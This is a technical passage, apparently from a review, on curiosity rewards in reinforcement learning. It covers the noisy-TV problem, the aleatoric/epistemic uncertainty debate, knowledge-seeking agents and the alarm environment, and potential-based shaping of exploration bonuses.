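The curious agents were far behind random search at first and needed more than 8,000 trials to overtake it. Storck and colleagues explain that such an agent takes a while to find out where it can expect to learn something. The reward itself probably adds to the delay, because they set it to zero for the first trial of any action and a deterministic action earns nothing after that, so the agent has no incentive to try new actions. The random agent tries everything early and learns the deterministic part with little effort.

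In the larger world, with 100 states and 100 actions, the advantage was much greater. Here Storck and colleagues measured the entropy of the estimated probabilities. This entropy starts near zero, because an action looks fully predictable after one trial, and climbs towards the true total of 460.5.

| Entropy reached | Steps, random search | Steps, curious agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3.0 million | 1.1 million | 2.7 |
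| 370 | 29 million | 2.5 million | 12 |
| 459 | 1.6 billion | 26 million | 62 |
| 460 | not computed | 68 million | – |

A short calculation reproduces these numbers. An entropy estimated from n trials with K possible outcomes is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats, the same expression that gave the learnable part of the coin tosses. With 100 outcomes and 100 random actions, the total shortfall is about 4,950/n. To reach 459, the shortfall must drop to 1.5, which takes about 3,300 trials of each action, or 330,000 visits to the last state. A randomly moving agent is in that state one step in 4,951, so it needs about 1.6 billion steps, as the experiment found. An agent that always takes the shortest way back is there about one step in 50 and needs about 16 million steps, not far from the curious agent's 26 million. By the same formula, random search would have needed about 4.7 billion steps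 to reach 460, which is why Storck and colleagues ran out of computing time.

The reward led the agent to the right place almost as directly as possible. But the experiment can't show that the agent avoids the noise trap, because the noise is the only thing left to learn in these worlds. An agent with a plain surprisal bonus would also have learned to return quickly to the last state, and would probably have done about as well. The two agents would differ only in a world with something else to learn after the random state's probabilities were known, and Storck and colleagues did not build one.

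Their method also needs a table of states that the agent meets repeatedly. Like visit counts, it breaks down on camera images because the images rarely repeat exactly, so nearly every trial would be a first trial and yield nothing.

### From the white-noise screen to the noisy TV

Schmidhuber repeated the warning several times over the following years. In his 2005 paper *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, he described two principles, rewarding a predictor's errors (1990) and rewarding its improvements (1991). He added that rewarding errors goes wrong where they stay high because of noise or the predictor's own limits. Yet Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and colleagues again used prediction errors directly as curiosity rewards in 2004 and 2005. Schmidhuber writes that Frédéric Kaplan and Oudeyer did so too before switching to improvements, although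 their 2004 paper was titled *Maximizing learning progress*.

One reason researchers returned to raw prediction error is that it is available at every step without extra computation, while the model's improvement is harder to measure. A fair comparison needs to test the old and new models on the same data, ideally everything the agent has ever observed, so each measurement takes more computation as the agent gets older. Schmidhuber conceded in 2006 that every implementation, including his own, had made simplifying assumptions instead of using so thorough a measure.

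Schmidhuber's lecture *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes two agents that see nothing interesting. One always stays in the dark, where its observations never change. The other sits in front of a screen full of white noise, which conveys a great deal of information in the technical sense but follows no pattern it could discover. He concluded that an agent should be rewarded only when its compression of past observations improves, and not for predictability or unpredictability themselves. In the 2010 review, Schmidhuber used the two agents again and added a world of coloured boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress only needs to follow the rule of opening the next unopened red box.

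By then other researchers had drawn the distinction. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology of intrinsic motivation (2007) listed predictive models and learning progress under separate headings, and a related paper by Oudeyer and colleagues called them "error maximization" and "progress maximization". Schmidhuber complained in the review that the typology's headings overlapped, since information-theoretic models are one kind of predictive model and many of them also reward learning progress. He added that, according to Oudeyer, he and Kaplan had meant to present learning progress as a special case of predictive models, but the editors had inserted misleading headings by mistake.

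It isn't clear who first replaced Schmidhuber's screen with a television. In their large-scale study of August 2018, Burda and colleagues wrote of "a common thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem", so they weren't claiming the name as their own. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz in *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that this thought experiment inspired their experiment. The August study used the remote-control version of the television. In their October paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues described a television showing white noise, much like Schmidhuber's screen. Google Research's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* also used the name that month and compared the agent's behaviour to procrastination.

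In the October paper, the researchers also explained why they did not simply adopt the 1991 remedy. They credited Schmidhuber, Oudeyer and others with measuring how much the model improves instead of how wrong it is. But they wrote that such methods tend to require a lot of computation and to be hard to scale to the large amounts of experience they trained their agents on.

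## When is unpredictability really irreducible?

Whether unpredictability is irreducible depends on what the agent observes, what its model can represent and how the model learns. Schmidhuber's 1991 warning covered both noise and rules that are too hard to learn, because prediction error stays high in both cases. A different camera, a larger network or a better training method can make apparent noise learnable. Without such a change, the agent collects the same bonus as it would for true randomness.

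### One screen, four versions

An agent again watches the screen of 200 black or white pixels. Its model has settled on guessing medium grey, so the squared error is 50 on every frame. Four mechanisms could produce these frames.

In the first version, a radioactive source sets the pixels. In physics, there is no way to predict when an atom will decay, so the error can't fall below 50 even with more data, a better model or a better sensor.

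In the second version, a computer program calculates the pixels from a starting number, the seed. The frames look random, but anyone who knows the program and the seed can compute them all in advance. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a single frame almost always rules out all but one. A model that had the program and tried a million seeds per second would find the right one within 72 minutes. Its surprisal would be 32 bits on the first frame and zero on every later one. A model that treats the pixels as coin tosses has a surprisal of 200 bits on every frame. More frames don't help it, because the first one already contains enough information to identify the seed. Ordinary training is unlikely to help either, because neural networks learn by small corrections, and a nearly correct seed gives frames no closer to the truth than any other wrong seed does. Computers normally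 produce random numbers this way, so the noisy televisions in simulated mazes are probably pseudo-random too.

In the third version, the screen loops a film of 10,000 frames that have so little in common that a model can predict them only by storing them. Storing them all takes 2 million bits. A network with 1,000 adjustable 32-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits, enough for 160 frames. If it stored those perfectly and guessed grey for the rest, its average error would still be about 49. A large enough network could learn the whole film, and its error would fall with each showing.

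In the fourth version, the screen is a window onto a long paper strip of random patterns. The strip moves one frame per step and is too long to repeat during training, so no model can predict the next frame from the earlier ones. A camera that showed the whole strip would make the task easy, because the next view is the current one shifted by a frame. But a camera that showed only one frame beyond the window would not lower the bonus at all. The agent could predict what would appear in the window, but a new unpredictable frame would come into the camera's view at every step. A better sensor helps only if it shows enough of the hidden cause to make the cause itself predictable.

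| Source of the frames | More data | Better model or learner | Better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True static | No help | No help | No help |
| Pseudo-random generator | No help after the first frame | Helps if it finds the seed | Helps if it reads the seed and the model can run the program |
| Film | Helps only if the model is large enough | Helps | Helps if it shows the whole reel |
| Hidden strip | No help | No help | Helps if it shows the whole strip |

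The bonus depends only on the guess and the observation, so it is about 50 in all four cases. The earlier split into noise, squared bias and model variance separates them. For the static and the strip, the 50 is noise. For the generator and the film, the next frame follows from the current one, so the noise term is zero and nearly all of the error is squared bias. More data reduces squared bias only if the model can represent the right answer and training can find it. A small network can't represent the right answer for the film, and training doesn't find it for the generator even when the network is large.

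### Four causes of prediction error

Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation lists causes of prediction error that cover all these cases. The error on a poster the agent has only just seen comes from too little training data, and the error on the static comes from stochasticity. Model misspecification covers both the film, where the model class is too limited and a larger network is needed, and the strip, where necessary information is missing and a camera is needed. Learning dynamics explains the error on the generator if the network is large enough to run the program but training never finds it.

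Random network distillation avoids prediction errors from stochasticity and model misspecification by giving the agent a different prediction task, with a deterministic answer that the predictor can represent. The paper does not claim that this also avoids errors from learning dynamics.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues had already noted that an environment need not be truly random to cause trouble. They wrote that a poor learning algorithm, an overly limited model class or partial observability (when the agent sees only part of what determines the next observation) "can lead to exactly the same problem". They hadn't seen the problem in their games, and the television they built to demonstrate it changed channels at random, so they did not test the remark about weak learners. But it follows directly from the formula for the bonus.

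### Relative to what?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the standard account of the distinction. They compare three predictors:

- the best possible prediction for each input, given the true probabilities;
- the best predictor within the class of models that the designer chose;
- the predictor that training actually produced.

Even the best possible prediction can be wrong if the outcome is random, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty includes model uncertainty, which is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one in the model class, and approximation uncertainty, which is the gap between the best one in the class and the trained predictor. On this account, the uncertainty about the film and the generator is epistemic, however long the error stays at 50.

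The account assumes a fixed set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the effect of adding an input with two groups of points that overlap when a learner measures only one feature. In the overlap, even the best predictor has to guess. A second feature separates the groups completely, and the aleatoric uncertainty disappears. However, a model with more inputs usually needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to increase. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, likewise says that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people call irreducible.

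Engineers had reached a similar view earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory otherwise. By this definition, the static from the generator changes from aleatory to epistemic when the modeller thinks of looking for the seed.

Some randomness is still not a matter of viewpoint. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes practical irreducibility, which depends on the chosen model, from fundamental irreducibility, which belongs to the physical theory itself. A die roll, a coin toss whose physical state somebody could measure, the generator's output and the effects of a hidden cause are all irreducible only in the practical sense. Radioactive decay is the usual example of the fundamental kind. An agent that can only watch the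 screen cannot tell the two kinds apart.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. The agent in front of the strip has this problem. It can estimate how often each pixel is white as precisely as it likes, but its data contain no sign that the explanation for the pixels is behind the wall.

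### The dispute about the two categories

Since 2024, several papers have argued that the distinction is too ambiguous for the work that researchers ask of it. The most common way to calculate the two parts starts from a set of candidate models, each with a probability:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the candidates' predictions + mutual information

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it measures how much the next observation is expected to reveal about which candidate is right. The table applies the formula, in bits, to three beliefs about a coin.

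| Belief about the coin | Entropy of the next toss | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three beliefs give heads a probability of 50%, so the surprisal bonus for the next toss is 1 bit in each case. After that toss, the bonus drops to zero for the coin with two identical sides but stays at 1 bit per toss for the fair coin.

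Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language models, use a learner with the third belief to show how definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If it means disagreement between candidate models, it is at its maximum, because the two candidates make opposite predictions. If it means the number of models the learner still considers possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. A third definition depends on how much similar training data the learner has seen, which can't be determined from the belief alone. They list seven definitions of epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or both.

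Their example for aleatoric uncertainty is a simpler version of the film problem, in which a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve. Some researchers call the error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model can.

For a curious agent, the conflict over the coins matters less than it may seem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) faults mutual information for, among other things, giving complete ignorance about a coin's bias a smaller epistemic score than the belief that the coin has two identical sides. It recommends a split based on variance instead, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already pointed out that variance isn't largest under complete ignorance either. An agent choosing which coin to toss needs to know how much the next toss will teach it. On average,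 it learns 0.28 bits about the coin of unknown bias and a full bit about the other, so mutual information ranks them correctly here.

A more serious criticism for a designer is that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not separate the two. Kirchhof and colleagues report a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a companion article in ICLR Blogposts, adds that this held for all twelve methods compared. The two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human labellers would disagree. A curiosity bonus that used one of these epistemic estimates in place of the raw error would probably still favour noisy places.

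Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also be too low. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), they can shrink as models grow, even when the training data remain inadequate. An agent with a large network might then get little curiosity reward for exploring places it hardly knows.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the reducible kind, can contradict the usual measure of it. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and hidden, and the result determines what a learner would see in place B. In place A, the learner sees fresh coin tosses unrelated to the hidden one. If all its data come from A, its uncertainty about B stays at 1 bit, however much it collects. The measure classes the whole bit as epistemic, even though only a different kind of data,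 such as a single look at B, can remove it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that only a different source of data can reduce.

The agent that never leaves the television in the five-room corridor is in this position with respect to rooms 3 to 5. Its policy determines what data it collects, so its own behaviour can make a reducible uncertainty permanent. Occasional visits to other rooms can in principle prevent this, but only if they are frequent enough. If only one observation in 10,000 comes from B, Young's bounds imply that the learner needs roughly 10,000 observations before it can expect to learn much.

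Young also tested a common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. In a noisy version of the two-place problem, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats, but the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. All eight had learned the same hedged prediction without learning the fact that would reduce the uncertainty. That prediction gives the lowest training loss for a network that receives only observations from A, so better training brings the networks closer together. This was a small constructed problem, so it shows that agreement can mislead but not how often it does.

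### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders can reply that Young's example refutes only a careless definition. A weaker definition says epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that some data could reduce, and a single look at B would reduce the uncertainty in the example. Young accepts that most practitioners would give this definition if asked, but objects that it makes reducibility depend on which data the learner may collect. Many systems still respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, however their designers would define it.

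*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both reducible and irreducible uncertainty from a single quantity, the expected loss calculated from the model's own probabilities. The choice of loss then determines how each is measured, which answers the complaint that researchers choose their measures arbitrarily. But the derivation also produces a third term, the discrepancy between the model and the true distribution, which generally can't be calculated without knowing that distribution. The other two terms can be calculated from the model alone, so any errors in the model carry over to them.

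There is also some evidence that the two estimates can measure different things in practice. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates the epistemic part from variance across an ensemble and the aleatoric part from a learned measure of ambiguity. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's confusion, and the aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement. However, the aleatoric estimate did so only where labels recording that disagreement were available, and an agent in front of a screen has no such labels.

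The critics would keep the terms. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that they convey the rough intention behind a method and remain important when a learner chooses which data to collect next, which is close to what a curious agent does. They ask researchers to state what they mean by each term and how they want to use the estimate. This removes much of the disagreement, because once the sensor, the class of models and the source of data are fixed, both sides can say what more data would and wouldn't achieve.

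### Can this model still improve here?

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to measure, which includes a model's current uncertainty, its accuracy, the spread of the data and the effect of more data. They propose a definition of reducible uncertainty that suits curiosity rewards well, based on the choice of a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. In the limit of infinite data, this splits uncertainty exactly into reducible and irreducible parts. Since real data is finite, they recommend estimating the expected reduction from a finite number m of further observations.

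A model's uncertainty can rise while its error falls, so a designer has to choose whether to reward reductions in uncertainty or in error. The simple pixel-counting model from the earlier table begins by guessing that every pixel is black. If its guess is the probability it gives to white, it starts with no uncertainty and an expected squared error of 100 on static. As it learns that the pixels are random, its uncertainty, measured as a variance, rises from 0 to 50 while its error falls from 100 to 50. The agent would therefore get a negative reward for learning this if the reward were based on reduced uncertainty, but a positive one if it were based on reduced error.

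For curiosity, the useful quantity is therefore

expected improvement = expected error now − expected error after m more observations

With the pixel-counting model, all four versions of the screen have an average error of 55 after nine frames, and ten more frames would lower it by 2.5. After 99 frames the error is 50.5, and another hundred frames would lower it by only 0.25. The agent should leave in all four cases, and it doesn't need to know which mechanism is behind the screen. Bhaskara and Wang's learned error baseline likewise absorbs both the noise and whatever their model is too weak to learn. They want the agent to seek what is learnable "not just in principle but in practice".

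Whether unpredictability counts as irreducible depends on the horizon m. With some rules, a learner makes no progress for a long time and then improves quickly, so over a short horizon these rules would be classed as noise. Young similarly argues that a flat curve in a test can't prove that uncertainty is irreducible, because slow learning also looks flat over a limited number of observations.

Improvement in one place can also depend on data from another. Suppose a window in room 4 shows the whole paper strip, and the agent can remember what it saw there. Before the agent has been to room 4, watching the screen in room 2 teaches it nothing, so it is right to leave. Afterwards the screen is predictable, and a few more visits would teach the model how the strip and the screen are connected. If the reward permanently treated the screen as unlearnable, the agent would have no incentive to make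 those visits, so any estimate of what is learnable must be revisable.

The distinction is still useful to the designer, even though the agent can ignore it. The four flat error curves look alike, so the designer has to change something to find out whether their causes differ. A larger network lowers the error on the film, and a camera with a wider view lowers it on the strip. If neither helps, the screen may be showing true static or the output of a pseudorandom generator whose seed nobody has looked for.

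## What has been proved about agents that maximise surprise?

An agent that maximises surprisal can choose noise over gaining knowledge even if it learns and plans perfectly, and in some environments it does so whatever its discount factor. An agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs about the world gets no reward from noise. These results concern ideal agents, which keep exact probabilities for every environment they consider possible and always find the best plan. The proofs therefore show what behaviour a reward encourages without the learning difficulties that kept the agent at the television in the five-room corridor.

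### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and has no task except to explore its whole world. Orseau placed it halfway between two theoretical models, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses such predictions to collect reward. Like any ordinary agent, AIXI has to divide its time between collecting reward and looking for better rewards. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau pointed out that his agent has no such conflict because it earns reward by exploring.

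The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and gives each world ν a probability w(ν). Given the history so far and the chosen action, world ν produces the next observation x with probability ν(x). The agent's own prediction is the weighted average

p(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

and after seeing x it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

w′(ν) = w(ν) · ν(x) / p(x)

John Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) compares three agents that hold such beliefs and differ only in their reward.

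| Agent | Reward for observing x |
|---|---|
| Shannon | −log p(x), the surprisal |
| Square | −p(x) |
| KL | Σ w′(ν) · log(w′(ν)/w(ν)), the information gain |

The Square agent's reward is always negative, and it is closer to zero for less likely observations. Some definitions of the KL agent replace the formula in the table with the drop in the entropy of its beliefs, which has the same average.

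By Bayes' rule, w′(ν)/w(ν) equals ν(x)/p(x). Putting this into the formula for information gain and rearranging gives

−log p(x) = information gain + Σ w′(ν) · (−log ν(x))

The last term is the surprisal that x would still have for someone who knew which world they were in, averaged over the worlds the agent now considers possible. It is the entropy part of the earlier split into entropy and KL divergence, applied here to beliefs about whole worlds.

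In a deterministic world this term is zero, because someone who knew the world could predict every observation. The Shannon agent and the KL agent therefore earn the same reward. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. That is, in any of these environments, the value of each agent's behaviour approaches the best value attainable from the point it has reached.

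Even here, an entropy-seeking agent may fail to seek knowledge if its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1 and it does not correct for this. Solomonoff's mixture can produce such probabilities because it includes programs that stop producing output. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example of the failure with two environments and one action that tells them apart.

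A noisy observation has the same probability in every world, so ν(x) = p(x), the beliefs do not change, and the information gain is zero. All the surprisal is therefore in the last term. If the noise has 256 equally likely values, the Shannon agent earns 8 bits per step forever, and the KL agent earns nothing.

*AIXIjs* demonstrates this in a grid world with a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produces random observations from a set so large that each one is less likely than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the KL agent ignored it. Aslanides designed the tile to defeat the first two agents, so the demonstration doesn't show that noise usually traps them this quickly. With a smaller set of observations, these agents might explore for a while first.

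In the 2013 interview, Orseau said that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and that it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze five years later. Orseau also argued that an agent can fake a reward signal by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge this way, because it already knows whatever it would put there. An agent can still manipulate its environment to increase a surprisal reward, as in the remote-control version of the noisy TV.

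### What the KL agent learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined the KL agent for any countable list of worlds, including random ones. They proved that it does not treat noise as information, that it avoids actions leading to traps it cannot leave, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The prediction result requires conditions on the prior and on how far ahead the agent plans, and requires that a policy with the greatest expected information gain exists.

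The reasoning starts from a limit on the total reward. The expected information gain of a step equals the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Adding up the drops over T steps gives

total expected gain = entropy of the starting beliefs − expected entropy after T steps

When the list of worlds is countable, entropy is never negative, so the total reward cannot exceed the entropy of the starting beliefs. If that entropy is finite, the reward must shrink towards zero.

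Now call the true world μ, and consider any policy the agent might follow from here. Its expected information gain is

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ p)

where KL(ν ‖ p) is the KL divergence between the observations that world ν would produce under this policy and the agent's prediction of them. No term is negative, so the true world's term, w(μ) · KL(μ ‖ p), is no larger than the whole sum. The sum in turn is no larger than the gain from the agent's own policy, because the agent chose the policy with the greatest gain. That gain shrinks towards zero as the limited total runs out. The weight w(μ) does not shrink to zero, because the average of 1/w(μ) never rises when μ is the true world. KL(μ ‖ p) must therefore go to zero for every policy.

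For example, if the agent assigns the true world a probability of 0.1 and its best policy has an expected reward of 0.001 bits, then no policy can have a KL divergence above 0.01 bits. The agent stops earning reward only when it would learn little from any policy, including those it never tries.

The theorem covers only the options still open to the agent. If the agent has already made a choice it cannot undo, we cannot use the theorem to tell whether another choice would have taught it more.

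### The alarm environment

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built an environment around such a choice. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent selects one of two permanent modes:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then switches the display off.
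- Play leaves the display on but does not answer the question.

After startup, the steps alternate between the display and the alarm. In play mode, each display step shows a digit, which the agent chooses by pressing one of two buttons, and a colour, which a fair coin decides. Each alarm step shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment, in both modes. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The entropy of these beliefs is

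½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 3 + … = 2 bits

The startup observation has 2 bits of entropy in both modes. Inspection shows an equally likely yes or no, plus a coin-flip colour, and play shows one of four equally likely labels. The table gives the expected reward in bits for each kind of step.

| Step | Surprisal, inspection | Surprisal, play | Information gain, inspection | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
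| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Every display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Third alarm step | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| All steps together | 3 | unlimited | 2 | 2 |

In the surprisal columns, play is never worse than inspection at any step and is better by a full bit at every display step. A discount factor multiplies both modes' rewards by the same number at each step, so it cannot reverse the order. With γ = 0.99, play is worth 53.7 bits and inspection 2.96; with γ = 0.1, the values are 2.11 and 2.01. Viteri and colleagues proved that for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that maximise surprisal are exactly those that skip inspection. The same holds for the Square reward, which is −1 at a blank display and −½ on average at a coin flip.

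Orseau and colleagues had already shown that agents rewarded for surprise seek noise. The analysis of the alarm environment adds a complete list of the best policies and a measure of what each one misses. The agent predicts the display as well as possible, because the rule that generates the colours is known and the same in every possible world.

The claim holds for every discount factor only because the two options tie at startup. If play began with a blank screen, inspection would have an initial advantage of 2 bits, and an agent with a discount factor below about 0.75 would inspect. A more far-sighted agent would still choose the coin flips, because they would keep surprising it forever, while the answer would surprise it only once.

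### Whose history can reproduce whose?

To call inspection the better exploration, one needs a definition of exploration that does not come from any of the rewards. Viteri and colleagues compare two policies, A and B, by asking whether the history collected under A can replace the history that B would have collected. A decoder takes a history from A and turns it into an imitation of a history from B. It may toss coins, but it does not know which world is the true one. Its error is the largest difference, over all events, between the probability of the event in the imitation and in the real thing. The score of the best decoder is

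error = min over decoders of (max over worlds of the difference)

Policy A explores at least as well as B if, for every finite length of B's history, a long enough history from A makes this error arbitrarily small. If A explores at least as well as B but B does not explore at least as well as A, then A strictly dominates B. When someone uses the history to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, replacing the real history with an imitation lowers the best expected payoff by at most this error.

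An inspecting agent can imitate a playing one perfectly, because it has the same alarm observations and can simulate the display by tossing its own coins. Its actual display is still off, so it loses the use of the display but no evidence about the world.

A playing agent cannot imitate an inspecting one. Suppose the alarm has been silent so far, and compare the world where it never rings with a world where it rings after the history ends. The playing agent's history is the same in both worlds, so the decoder gives each answer with the same probability in both. If it answers "never" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, and one of these is at least ½. More generally, a policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, however long it watches afterwards.

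The permanent error of ½ is a worst case, because the definition uses the least favourable world for each length of history. By the agent's own probabilities, the loss is much smaller. After ten silent alarm steps, the chance that the alarm will still ring is about 0.1%, so the agent is almost certain of the answer without having inspected. Judged on the average case, the surprisal-maximiser has lost mainly time, though it can never catch up if the standard is a guarantee in every world.

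Viteri and colleagues applied the same test to a count-based bonus, which might seem safer because it shrinks with repetition. The bonus is based on a 2016 method by Marc Bellemare and colleagues for estimating visit counts from a probability model. In the alarm environment, the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has already seen N times. When the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps, every optimal policy skips inspection.

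Play earns more because it produces more distinct observations. After inspection almost every observation is the same, so one count grows quickly and its bonus shrinks. Play spreads the observations over several labels, each with a lower count. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent can earn at most 202, while an agent that keeps pressing one button in play mode earns at least 278. The agent therefore makes the wrong choice even though the bonus fades to an average of zero per step. A reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe, also leads the agent to play, because in play mode it controls the digit.

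### The limits of information gain

An agent that maximises discounted information gain chooses to inspect at any discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the discounted gain is 1.68 bits for inspecting and 1.27 bits for playing. The coin flips add nothing to either total, and neither policy can gain more than the 2 bits of uncertainty in the agent's starting beliefs.

In some problems, the total reward has no fixed ceiling. An agent that considers every possible bias of a coin starts with infinite entropy in its beliefs, and its total reward grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the reward per toss still fades, as in the example of the million coin tosses.

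Viteri and colleagues also found cases where information gain, or a reward much like it, fails. In one, shown in the last row of the table, inspection and play both earn exactly 2 bits in total without discounting, because the playing agent's uncertainty also disappears in the long run. Every policy then earns the same total, including those that never inspect. A discount factor just below 1 breaks the tie in favour of inspection. The tie arises because there are infinitely many possible worlds. They proved that with finitely many worlds, each with a positive probability, a strictly better explorer always earns a higher undiscounted total.

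How one measures a change in beliefs also matters. Orseau and colleagues had considered a reward equal to the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities, a relative of the count-based measure that Storck and colleagues tried in 1995. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and permanently hides the fourth. Each single bit moves half of the total probability from one set of worlds to another, which gives a reward of 1, so the three bits give 3 in total. Revealing all four at once gives only 1.875. An agent with this reward therefore prefers to learn less, for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards. Information gain gives a reward of 4 bits for the full answer and at most 3 for the single bits, so an agent that maximises it chooses to reveal all four.

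Rewards for learning progress can fail for another reason. Viteri and colleagues examined compression progress, Schmidhuber's version of this reward, which an agent earns by finding a shorter description of its past observations. In their example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit about the world, and the other shows the result of a coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first. A compressor that doesn't know which button is which receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability from either, so each policy earns the same expected reward if the buttons are swapped. A best policy that starts with the left button is therefore still a best policy when that button shows the coin toss. Information gain avoids this problem only because the agent is told which observations depend on the world.

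Complete exploration may also be impossible. If a machine lets the agent read one of two unknown bits and then goes blank, no reward can make the agent learn both. Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that always increases when a policy explores strictly better, but proved that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. All their results assume that the agent has a correct list of possible worlds and exact probabilities for them. Practical agents with neural networks can only approximate the information gain, so the guarantees do not automatically apply to them.

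### Paying the bonus as a difference of potentials

Adding a bonus to the extrinsic reward can change which policy is optimal. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a simple example in which an agent can pull any of 100 levers, and one of them always gives a reward of 10. A bonus for varied behaviour, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, made the agent switch back and forth between that lever and the others. This maximised the combined reward, but the agent collected less extrinsic reward than if it had always pulled the right lever.

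Andrew Ng and colleagues had found a remedy in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, and pays the agent the discounted change in that number:

bonus = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Over a long run these payments cancel:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. As long as Φ stays within fixed bounds, the total bonus depends only on where the agent started, so it cannot make one policy better than another.

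Lidayan and colleagues extended this from states to whole histories, so Φ can depend on everything the agent has observed, including how good its model is. They treat the learning algorithm as the policy and ask which algorithm collects the most extrinsic reward on average over the problems it might face. A bonus that is a difference of potentials on the history never changes the best algorithm, while any other bonus changes it in at least one problem.

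Now let Φ be the prediction error. In front of static the error stays at a constant E, and each step pays

γE − E = −(1 − γ)E

For the 200-pixel screen of static, with E = 50 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.5 per step. If it arrives from a place where the error is zero, it first receives 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. The later losses, discounted, also add up to 49.5, so watching the screen forever is worth 0 in total. In the earlier example with a bonus weight of 0.01, static was worth more than a task that gave a reward of +1 every 100 steps, but with the bonus in potential form, static is worth 0 and the agent does the task.

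However, the bonus no longer favours exploration either. The agent also gets a positive bonus for entering an unexplored room, but loses it again as the model learns the room and the error falls. If the error drops from 50 to 0 in one step, the bonus for that step is −50, so the agent is penalised most when it learns the most. Without an extrinsic reward, all policies are equally good, so with this bonus, the agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games would have had no reason to prefer playing to standing still.

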